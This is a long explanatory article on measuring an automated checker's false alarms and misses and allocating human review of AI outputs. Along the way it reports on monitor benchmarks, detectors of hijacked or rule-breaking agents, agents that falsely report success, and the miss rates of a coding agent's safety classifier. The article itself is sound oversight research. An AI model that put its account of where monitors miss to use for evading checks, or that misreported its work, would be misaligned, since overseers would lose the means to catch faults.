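# Using a model's known error pattern to decide what humans should review

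## False alarms, misses and the review budget

Models produce answers, code changes, mathematical proofs and actions such as deleting files faster than people can check them, so many organisations put an automated checker between the model and the human reviewers. The checker, usually a second model and sometimes a set of fixed rules, flags suspect outputs and lets the others through. It can flag a sound output (a false alarm) or pass a faulty one (a miss), and it rarely does both equally often. People who know which error their checker makes more often can work out where the remaining faults probably are and spend their limited review time there.

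Reviewers' time can become scarcer when AI speeds up the work they check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. This was a single company and an unusually keen adopter, so the pace elsewhere may be slower. Each check can also take a long time. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of bug-finding tools in industry, manually checking one warning took about 20 minutes over several rounds. At that speed, 1,000 reviews would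 take about 330 hours, or two months of one person's full-time work.

### The basic terms

A fault is an output or action that a fully informed reviewer would reject. Every other output is sound. A flag is the checker's verdict that an output is faulty, and an output without a flag has passed. Setting the verdict against the truth gives four cases:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
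| **Output is faulty** | caught fault | miss |
| **Output is sound** | false alarm | correct pass |

The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the checker flags, and the miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that it passes. Each rate comes from one row of the table, and together they form the checker's error profile. This profile may vary a lot between kinds of case. For example, a code checker might catch nearly every crash but overlook most security holes.

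Two more quantities connect the profile to the reviewers' work. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty before any checking. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are faulty, so it comes from the left-hand column. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty. A reviewer who works through flagged outputs all day may find that few of them are faulty, even when the false alarm rate is low. The review budget is the number of outputs reviewers can check, or the hours they can spend checking.

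### Other names for the same errors

Researchers often write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the meaning of these terms depends on what the researchers call positive. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that watch other models for misbehaviour, treats misbehaviour as the positive class, and its miss rate and false alarm rate match the definitions above. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) screens mathematical solutions and treats a valid solution as positive. Its "false negative" is therefore a valid solution that the checker rejected, which is a false alarm under the definitions above.

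*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied language models as judges of feedback that other models had written on students' Python programs. The positive class was valid feedback, and the judges mostly had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. This means they had a false alarm rate under 4% and a miss rate over 75%. A reader who took a "true positive" for a caught fault would wrongly conclude that these judges catch almost everything. The paper also uses "precision" for the share of a model's feedback that is valid, which is one minus the base rate of invalid feedback and does not depend on what the judges flag.

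The denominators of error rates vary too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, takes a system's flags on clean copies of papers and defines the "false-positive rate" as the share that a panel judged clearly false. This rate can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%. All figures below use the table's definitions of false alarms and misses, whatever their original names.

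### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are faulty. A lenient checker with a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% examines them all. It flags 160 of the 200 faulty outputs and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, 650 in total. It passes the other 9,350, of which 40 are faulty.

75% of the outputs the checker flags are sound, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of sound outputs. When faults are rare, even a small error rate among the many sound outputs produces more flags than the faults do. People easily take "5% false alarms" to mean that 5% of the alarms are false, which is a case of the base-rate fallacy.

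If the two error rates are swapped, the result is a strict checker with a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 5%, and its piles of flagged and unflagged items are very different.

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 5% |
| Outputs flagged | 650 | 2,150 |
| Faults among them | 160 (25%) | 190 (9%) |
| Outputs passed | 9,350 | 7,850 |
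| Faults among them | 40 (1 in 234) | 10 (1 in 785) |

The strict checker catches 30 more faults than the lenient one but raises 1,470 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra fault. The ratio is this high because there are 49 sound outputs for every faulty one. One percentage point on the false alarm rate is therefore 98 outputs, while a point on the miss rate is only two. At 20 minutes per output, reading the lenient checker's flags would take about 217 hours and reading the strict checker's about 717.

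Overall accuracy is a bad guide to false alarms, misses or the review budget. The lenient checker is correct on 9,470 of the 10,000 outputs, while a checker that passed everything unread would be correct on 9,800 and catch no errors.

A quicker way to combine a checker's profile with the base rate is to divide the share of faults it catches by its false alarm rate. This ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for the lenient checker and 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for the strict one. Multiplying the ratio by the original odds of a fault, 1 to 49, gives the odds that a flagged item is faulty. For the lenient checker, these are 16 to 49, or 160 to 490. A checker with a higher ratio has higher precision at any given base rate, but how high that precision is also depends on the base rate.

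Real checkers behave much like the invented ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for tools that detect made-up references in papers, and its realistic base rate is also about 2%. At that rate, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools is correct. For the most aggressive tools, it is fewer than one in 35, even though they catch at least 87% of the made-up references. Varying the base rate between 1% and 5% left the ranking of the tools almost unchanged.

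In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI agents that break their rules, 8.1% of the test runs were faulty. A language-model judge with a false alarm rate of 5.6% and a miss rate of 4.6% had a precision of about 60%. A pattern-matching detector caught 86% of the faulty runs but also flagged 78% of the sound ones, so its precision was 9%, barely above the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random. If only 2% of runs were faulty, the judge's precision would fall to about 26% with the same error rates.

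Test sets often overstate a checker's precision because they contain far more faults than ordinary use does. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each of its 1,505 misbehaving samples with a benign one. On a set balanced like that, the lenient checker would have a precision of 94%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict unethical actions before they happen, avoids this by reporting precision at a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative only if its miss rate is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. The lenient checker would fail because its precision at that base rate would be 58%.

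Even after correcting for the base rate, an estimate of precision can be too high if the sound outputs in the test were too easy. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an 88% chance of ranking a random attacked run above a random unattacked one. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the unattacked runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard cases, which the detector flagged more often. A false alarm rate is an average over the sound outputs tested, so it changes with the mix of easy and hard ones.

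### A flag as a request, a flag as a block

The value of reviewing a flagged output depends on what has already happened to it. In some systems, a flag sends the output to a person, who decides what to do. Reviewers then catch faults by reading flagged outputs, and a false alarm takes up their time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When a simple detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs on one benchmark, it caught 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. For a human reviewer, finding one fault in every two reviews is an excellent yield. If the same detector stopped runs automatically, it would halt as many sound runs as false successes, which is why the paper calls it "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor".

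In other systems, a flag automatically blocks an output unless somebody releases it, so any faults in the flagged pile are already harmless. Reviewing that pile catches no new faults and only releases sound outputs that were wrongly blocked. With the lenient checker, that would happen in 490 of 650 reviews. The faults that can still do damage are among the outputs that passed, and a reviewer reading those at random would read about 234 for each fault found.

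*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic's coding agent uses a classifier to check its riskier actions before carrying them out. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told to find a safer way, and the system calls in a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier's first stage is a quick filter, told to err towards blocking, with a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. A slower second stage re-examines only what the filter flagged, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, this reduces wrongful blocks from roughly 850 to 40. The miss rate is much less certain because it is based on 52 dangerous actions.

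This design deliberately favours misses over false alarms, in a product meant to spare its users interruptions, so the remaining danger lies in actions that nobody was asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans began using it by default in August 2026.

Nie and colleagues also let the checker's rejections stand, but they send every solution that passes to a human expert. This suits their problem because valid solutions are rare, and the checker removes enough bad ones for experts to review the rest. A false alarm could lose a discovery, since no expert will look at the rejected solution.

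A single system can also use both kinds of verdict. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) give each case a score and set two cut-offs so that the group between them fits the review budget. People decide the cases in that group, while the system automatically accepts cases at one end of the scale and rejects those at the other. The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right, and it leaves all errors at the two ends uncorrected.

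### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Some review budgets are too small to cover every wrong answer. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ways of ordering a review queue of 720 answers, 360 of them wrong. With a budget of 144 reviews, even a perfect ordering would have left 60% of the wrong answers unread.

The 10,000 outputs pose a different difficulty, because the team doesn't know which 200 are faulty. Its 1,000 reviews amount to five for every fault, but it has only the checker's flagged and passed piles and an error profile to guide them. If the team treats the lenient checker's flags as requests for review, it can read all 650 flagged outputs and find 160 faults, provided the reviewers make no mistakes. Spending the remaining 350 reviews on a random sample of the 9,350 passed outputs would turn up one or two of the 40 missed faults. With the strict checker,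 the flagged outputs alone number more than twice the review budget.

If flagged outputs are blocked, reviewing 650 of them would release 490 sound ones but stop no more faults. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen passed outputs would find about four faults. How the team should divide its 1,000 reviews between flagged and passed outputs depends on the value of releasing a sound output compared with catching a fault, and on how much more likely faults are in some outputs than in others.

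## How uneven error profiles are found and measured

The team with 1,000 reviews could plan its work because it knew its checker's false alarm rate (5%) and miss rate (20%). In practice, a team has to measure those rates by having people judge some of the same outputs as the checker and comparing the verdicts. The methods below treat the human verdicts as correct, although reviewers make mistakes too.

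### Judges err in different directions

Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. They compared the verdicts with human labels for the feedback that six of the models had written. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also had the highest false alarm rate, 16.2%.

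Combining the judges helped only a little because they tended to miss the same faults. All 14 judges accepted the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback when at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it, caught 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback.

The veto looks much better for estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid. After the researchers repaired most of the many missing or malformed verdicts, the veto's largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. The estimate can be close because false alarms and misses partly cancel out. If 7.5% of the feedback were invalid, the veto would flag about 6.5% of all feedback, with 2.3% flagged correctly and 4.2% wrongly. The total is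 nearly right, but almost two-thirds of the flags are false. Such a judge can help a team estimate how many outputs are faulty even if it is poor at identifying which ones.

Other judges have quite different profiles. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four models whether answers to 1,124 questions respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Three of the judges missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT (the small GPT-4o-mini model) did the reverse. These are counts, however, and the test contained about twice as many acceptable answers as violations. Dividing by the size of each group gives the error rates:

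| Judge | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% (252 answers) | 10.2% (112 answers) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% (195) | 18.0% (198) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.8% (153) | 20.9% (229) |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.9% (16) | 74.3% (318) |

GPT-4o-mini made more than twice as many false alarms as misses, but its false alarm and miss rates are almost equal. Gemini's miss rate is twice its false alarm rate, even though it made nearly equal numbers of each error. Fanar, a Qatari model, had the most lopsided errors, and its figures leave out many cases because its safety filter often blocked it from judging violations.

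A model's error profile also depends on its prompt. When the researchers added four worked examples, Fanar's miss rate fell to about 55% and its false alarm rate rose to 2.7%. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate rose to 11.7% and its false alarm rate fell to 9.5%. A team that rewrites the prompt therefore needs to measure the error profile again.

All these figures exclude answers that the annotators considered partly acceptable. When forced to choose, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of these borderline answers violations, while Fanar accepted 91% of them. Borderline answers also occur in ordinary use, and a judge's tendency to accept or reject may matter most for them.

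Newer judges can also be uneven. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms of a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 pairs labelled by hand, the model missed 12.9% of the true matches but wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. The two error rates were almost equal for the language-model judge in the StepShield benchmark. The direction of the imbalance depends on the judge, the task and the prompt, so it is not safe to assume that a new judge will be too lenient.

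### From flags to faults

A judge's raw count of faults is usually wrong, but anyone who knows its two error rates can correct it. Let b again be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, and let r be the share of outputs that the judge flags. Every flag is either a caught fault or a false alarm, so

r = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f = f + b(1 − m − f).

Solving for b gives

b = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

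Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that judge other models.

Suppose that 60% of 10,000 outputs are valid and that a judge has a false alarm rate of 4% and a miss rate of 75%, much like the judges of the student feedback. It flags 1,000 of the 4,000 faulty outputs and 240 of the 6,000 valid ones. It passes the other 8,760, so 87.6% of the outputs appear valid. The formula gives b = (0.124 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.75 − 0.04) = 0.084/0.21 = 0.40, which means that 60% are valid, matching the true figure.

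The profile also shows that 3,000 of the 4,000 faulty outputs are in the passed pile, where they make up 34% of the outputs. If a flag already blocks an output, reviewers are needed on the passed pile. If a flag only requests a review, reviewers who read all 1,240 flagged outputs would find 1,000 faulty ones but miss the other 3,000.

The raw count is right when the base rate b equals f/(m + f), which is about 5% for this judge. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber misses and the judge reports too many faults. Above it, the judge reports too few. The same judge can therefore make a very good model look worse than it is and a poor model look better.

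Jain and colleagues used the same relation in a larger calculation. Each of their 14 judges evaluated feedback from each of 14 models, which gave 196 figures for the share of feedback judged valid. From these they estimated 42 unknowns, consisting of the true share of valid feedback for each model and two error rates for each judge. They used human labels for some of the models to constrain the estimates. Without any labels, the worst error was 15.8 points, because the calculation tended to reproduce the judges' shared leniency. With labels for one model's feedback, the worst error matched that of the best voting rule, and with labels for five models it fell to 1.2 points. Labelling the feedback from five models took about 200 hours.

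The correction can leave a lot of uncertainty even when the judge is accurate. Kim and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to label by hand. They estimated that a criticism by an AI reviewer and one by a human reviewer made the same point in 5.1% of pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 9.0%. At that rate, about 40% of the judge's matches would be false, even though it wrongly matched only 3.2% of the unrelated pairs. A small error in that 3.2% would therefore change the 5.1% estimate a lot.

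### When the judge is too weak to help

The formula's denominator, 1 − m − f, is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound and faulty outputs equally often and whose verdicts therefore carry no information. When J is small, the formula magnifies errors in the measured rates. For the judge above, J is 0.21. If its miss rate, as measured from the human labels, were 80% instead of 75%, the estimated base rate would rise from 40% to 53%. If its measured false alarm rate were 6% instead of 4%, the estimate would fall from 40% to 34%.

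Rare faults cause a similar problem even with a decent judge. The lenient checker from the earlier example flags 6.5% of outputs when 2% are faulty. A sample of 200 sound outputs would produce 10 false alarms on average but could easily produce 14, which would put the estimated false alarm rate at 7%. The formula would then give a negative number of faults.

Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected estimate. If people have labelled N₁ faulty and N₀ sound outputs, and the judge has examined so many others that r is known almost exactly, the variance is roughly

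[b²m(1 − m)/N₁ + (1 − b)²f(1 − f)/N₀] / J².

Because J is squared, halving it quadruples the variance. If J is low enough, the team would do better to ignore the judge and count the faults in its own random sample. Lee and colleagues calculate that when the two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to beat the human labels alone, and then only if roughly half the outputs are faulty. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of model answers, was good enough. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

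Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two sources. It takes the share of all outputs that the judge flagged and corrects it by the judge's average error in the human sample, without estimating the two error rates separately. Suppose people check 200 random outputs and find 80 faults, while the judge flagged only 25 of the 200. The judge's count was 55 too low, or 27.5 percentage points. Adding this to the 12.4% that the judge flagged overall gives 39.9%, close to the true 40%.

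A tuned version of the method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts say little about the truth. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered estimates have a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the tuned version makes the best possible use of the data. Their formulas give these approximate margins of error (95% confidence) for 200 random human labels and a very large number of judged outputs, 40% of them faulty:

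| Method | Weak judge (4% false alarms, 75% misses) | Lenient checker (5% false alarms, 20% misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7 points | ±7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±21 points | ±6 points |
| Prediction-powered | ±7 points | ±5 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±6 points | ±4 points |

With the weak judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction makes the estimate three times less precise than using the human labels alone, and even the tuned method barely improves on those labels. The better judge is worth using with any of the three methods.

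Rogan-Gladen still has an important advantage when the base rate changes. Suppose the 200 human labels came from an earlier batch in which only 10% of outputs were faulty. The judge's total for that batch would have been only 3.9 points too low, so the prediction-powered estimate for the new batch would be 16.3% instead of 40%. The two error rates from the old batch would still give the right answer, provided they hadn't changed. When Lee and colleagues simulated such changes, their estimate stayed unbiased and the prediction-powered one did not. A team that takes fresh random labels from every batch should therefore use the prediction-powered method, while one that reuses old labels may need Rogan-Gladen.

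With few human labels, it can help to limit the range of the estimated error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the base rate and both error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a range that the labels make plausible. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates steadier, and it reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%. When cases were grouped by the judge's confidence and each group could have different error rates, the reduction reached about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

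Reporting the judge's raw verdicts with a confidence interval is worse than any of these methods, because adding verdicts narrows the interval around the wrong value. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found that such 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Good agreement between the judge and humans doesn't prevent false findings either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software corrects for the judge's bias and does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

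### Dividing the human labels

A team that can choose which outputs to label has to decide how many should be faulty and how many sound. The variance formula above is smallest when the two numbers are in the ratio

b√(m(1 − m)) : (1 − b)√(f(1 − f)).

A group should get more labels the larger it is and the less predictable the judge is on it. For the weak judge with 40% of outputs faulty, this means splitting 200 labels into about 120 for faulty outputs and 80 for sound ones. The interval would be only about 7% narrower than with a random sample of 80 faulty and 120 sound outputs. For the lenient checker with 2% of outputs faulty, the best split is about 7 faulty and 193 sound, and the interval would be 27% narrower than with an equal split.

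The second split is ideal for estimating how many faults there are, but almost useless for estimating how often the checker misses them, because that estimate would rest on seven cases. A team that wants to measure the miss rate should collect as many faulty outputs as it can.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 labels of each kind, estimating the error rates, and using those estimates to divide the remaining labels. Because nobody knows whether an output is faulty before reading it, the faulty cases usually have to come from past incidents or deliberately planted faults. These may be easier or harder for the checker to spot than the faults that occur in use.

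Human labels also have to be divided between tasks, such as checking code for crashes and checking it for security holes. The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the basic answer in 1934, and *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) adapts it to AI predictions. The number of labels for a task should be proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of a label, and A is the variance that remains in the human labels after making the best use of the AI's prediction. A task that matters nine times as much as an otherwise identical one should get three times as many labels. The square root appears because each further label on the same task reduces the error by less than the one before.

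The difficulty, A, is unknown at the start, so Ye and colleagues estimate it as the labels come in. After each label, their method works out which task would gain the most per unit of cost from another label. It assumes that a task with few labels may be harder than it looks, so that a few lucky early results don't lead the team to neglect it.

In simulations, this method reached the same accuracy as an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions, where a model predicted people's answers, the saving was at most 4.5%. The method helps most when tasks differ greatly in importance, cost and difficulty. These results are for survey averages, so the savings for estimating a checker's error rates could be larger or smaller.

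### The faults nobody looks for

Many teams collect human labels by keeping the results of their reviews. If reviewers read only flagged outputs, the team can't calculate the miss rate from those records. The lenient checker flagged 650 outputs, and reviewers found that 160 were faulty and 490 were sound. They would have found the same numbers whether the outputs it passed contained 40 faults or 640, but the checker would have missed 20% of all faults in the first case and 80% in the second. The team can still calculate the checker's precision and estimate its false alarm rate fairly well, since that rate is 5.0% in the first case and 5.3% in the second. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when doctors give a definitive test only to patients who screened positive.

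When people read only what the checker passes, as in the system for screening mathematical solutions, they have the opposite blind spot, because they never learn how many good solutions the checker rejected.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of outputs, regardless of what the checker decided about them. This is the most direct way to measure misses, and it may also deter a model from hiding faults in outputs that would otherwise go unreviewed. If the team spent all 1,000 reviews on a random sample of the 10,000 outputs, it would expect to find about 20 faults, including 4 that the checker had passed. The estimated miss rate would then be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 42%.

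A simple random sample would include only about 65 of the 650 flagged outputs, so reviewers would miss many chances to catch faults. The team can instead review different groups of outputs at different rates, as long as it knows each output's chance of selection. It then weights each reviewed output by one divided by that chance, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose the team reads all 650 flagged outputs and 350 of the 9,350 passed ones, chosen at random. Each flagged output counts once. Each passed output had a 3.7% chance of selection, so each one in the sample represents about 26.7 outputs. If the team finds two faults among the 350, the estimate for all passed outputs is about 53 faults. Adding the 160 faults found among the flagged outputs gives a total of about 213, so the estimated miss rate is 53/213, or 25%.

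With so few faults in the sample, one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. The estimate would have been 14% if the reviewers had found one fault and 33% if they had found three. With two faults, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 8% to 55%. The weights are correct on average, but they can't make up for how few missed faults the reviewers found.

The method also fails if reviewers pick the outputs that look suspicious to them, because each output's chance of being selected is then unknown. A team can sample suspicious outputs more heavily if it sets the selection probabilities in advance, records them and gives every output some chance of being selected.

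Finding no faults still leaves some uncertainty. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that n random checks are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean checks, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". With 350 clean checks, the limit is about 0.86% of the passed pile, or 80 faults, so the checker could still be missing a third of all faults.

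To show that fewer than 0.1% of passed outputs are faulty, the team would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no faults. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. If the team found one fault among the 3,000, it could show only that the fault rate is below about 0.16%.

This is a limit on the fault rate among passed outputs. The miss rate is much harder to estimate. To show that a checker misses less than 0.1% of faults, people would need to test it on 3,000 faulty outputs and find that it caught them all. If 2% of outputs are faulty, they would have to read about 150,000 random outputs to find that many.

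Published miss rates often rest on small numbers. The final miss rate of 17% for Anthropic's coding-agent classifier comes from 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Its false alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 ordinary actions, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because sound outputs are usually plentiful. Narrowing the miss rate's interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 220 dangerous actions. Dividing the 52 actions into four kinds to see which the classifier misses most would leave about 13 of each, too few to estimate any kind's miss rate well.

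### When the profile changes

Even a carefully measured error profile may not hold for another model or kind of task. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates depend only on whether an output is right or wrong. The larger calculation by Jain and colleagues also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model it evaluates. That assumption worked well for the six models with human labels, which all did the same task.

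Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Youden's index varied widely:

| Judge and subject | Marking Gemma 3 | Marking Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
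| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges could tell Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones moderately well, but did little better than chance on Gemma 3's. Anyone who had tested Mistral Large only on Qwen's answers would have greatly overestimated its ability to check Gemma 3's.

Using one set of error rates for both models led to confident mistakes. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. When the error rates were measured separately for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. The tuned prediction-powered method correctly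 put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's index differs between the models before sharing a calibration. This can catch bad cases such as biology, but passing the check doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In mathematics, the measured differences in the index were small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

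It takes less work to label a small sample from each new model or period and check whether the old calibration still gives the right average. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on answers to 4,961 prompts. A calibration made on one system carried over to three similar ones but failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31. After such a failure, they recommend either recalibrating or not reporting an absolute score. Their reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the check can detect a change relative to a stronger model, but it may perform differently with human labels.

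A checker's average error isn't enough to decide what people should review. Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty, and the checker's miss rate rises by nine points while its false alarm rate rises by one. The extra misses and extra false alarms are equal in number, so they cancel out in the average error, and the total number of flags stays the same. More of the outputs that pass are now faulty, but the average would not show this.

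Tracking the miss rate itself requires many more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, a team needs about 80 faulty outputs from before the change and 80 from after it. If 2% of outputs are faulty, finding 80 takes about 4,000 random audits each time, four times the team's budget of 1,000 reviews.

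## Where an hour of review does most good

A team that knows its checker's error rates can estimate how many faults there are in the flagged outputs and in the passed ones. To decide which outputs to read, the team also needs to estimate what a review would change. A review helps only if the automated decision was wrong and the reviewer corrects it, and some corrections matter much more than others.

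### The value of one review

The automated decision is whatever happens to an output if nobody reads it. The expected value of a review is

V = e·k·L − (1 − e)·u·D − r

where

- e is the chance that the automated decision is wrong
- k is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision
- L is the cost of leaving the wrong decision in place
- u is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right decision
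- D is the cost of the new error this creates
- r is the cost of the reviewer's time.

People often forget the second term because they tend to think of review as harmless. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used mammograms from 50,000 women at two British screening centres. An AI tool replaced the second of two human readers, and 22 readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They overruled some of the tool's mistaken decisions to call women back for tests, but also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

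When there isn't time for every worthwhile review, the team should rank cases by value per minute, [e·k·L − (1 − e)·u·D]/t, where t is the length of the review, and work down the list until time runs out. Suppose some outputs have a 25% chance of a fault and take 20 minutes to check, while others have a 10% chance and take 5 minutes. If all faults cost the same and reviewers catch them all, an hour on the first kind finds 0.75 faults on average and an hour on the second finds 1.2, so the second kind should come first even though each output is less likely to have a fault. This ranking can go slightly wrong when a few long reviews take up most of the available time, because the last one may not fit.

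The formula leaves out what the team learns about its checker from each review. The team therefore still has to set aside some of the review budget for random audits, even if other reviews would correct more errors.

### Flagged outputs or passed ones

If a flag only marks an output for review, an unread output goes ahead whether or not it is flagged, so any faults in it get through. With the lenient checker, 24.6% of flagged outputs (160 of 650) are faulty, compared with 0.43% of passed ones (40 of 9,350). Because a flagged output is about 57 times as likely to be faulty, reviewers should read flagged outputs first unless faults in passed ones do at least 57 times as much harm or can be checked at least 57 times as fast.

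If flags block outputs, 75.4% of the blocks are mistakes because the output is sound. Let C_miss be the harm from a miss (passing a faulty output) and C_alarm the harm from a false alarm (blocking a sound one). If reviewers make no errors and all reviews take equally long, reading a flagged output prevents 0.754 × C_alarm of harm on average, and reading a passed one prevents 0.0043 × C_miss. Reading passed outputs is better only if a miss is more than about 176 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the strict checker, which passes only 10 faulty outputs in 7,850, a miss would have to be about 716 times as harmful.

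The table compares two ways to spend the team's 1,000 reviews when the lenient checker's flags block outputs. The savings are in units of one false alarm:

| Cost of a miss | 650 flagged and 350 passed | 1,000 passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 640 | 428 |
| 500 false alarms | 1,239 | 2,139 |

These comparisons use one fault rate for all passed outputs. A team that knows the checker's errors for each kind of output can use its review time much better. Suppose 500 of the passed outputs are security-related code changes and contain 20 of the 40 missed faults, a fault rate of 4%. If flags block outputs, reading these changes does more good than reading flagged outputs once a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. If flags only request review, the team has 350 reviews left after reading the flagged outputs. Using them on the security changes would find about 14 faults, instead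 of the one or two expected from a random sample of passed outputs.

Imperfect reviewers can change the answer even more. Suppose they recognise 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly reject 2% of sound ones. If they read all 650 blocked outputs, they would release about 480 sound ones but also 32 faulty ones, nearly as many as the checker missed. This does more harm than good if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Reviewing passed outputs becomes the better choice once a miss is about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, compared with 176 times if reviewers were perfect.

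### Two cut-offs from three costs

Some checkers give each output a probability of being faulty, p, instead of a simple flag. The probability is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of faults, so that 10% of the outputs with p = 10% are faulty. For each output, the team can choose the cheapest of three options:

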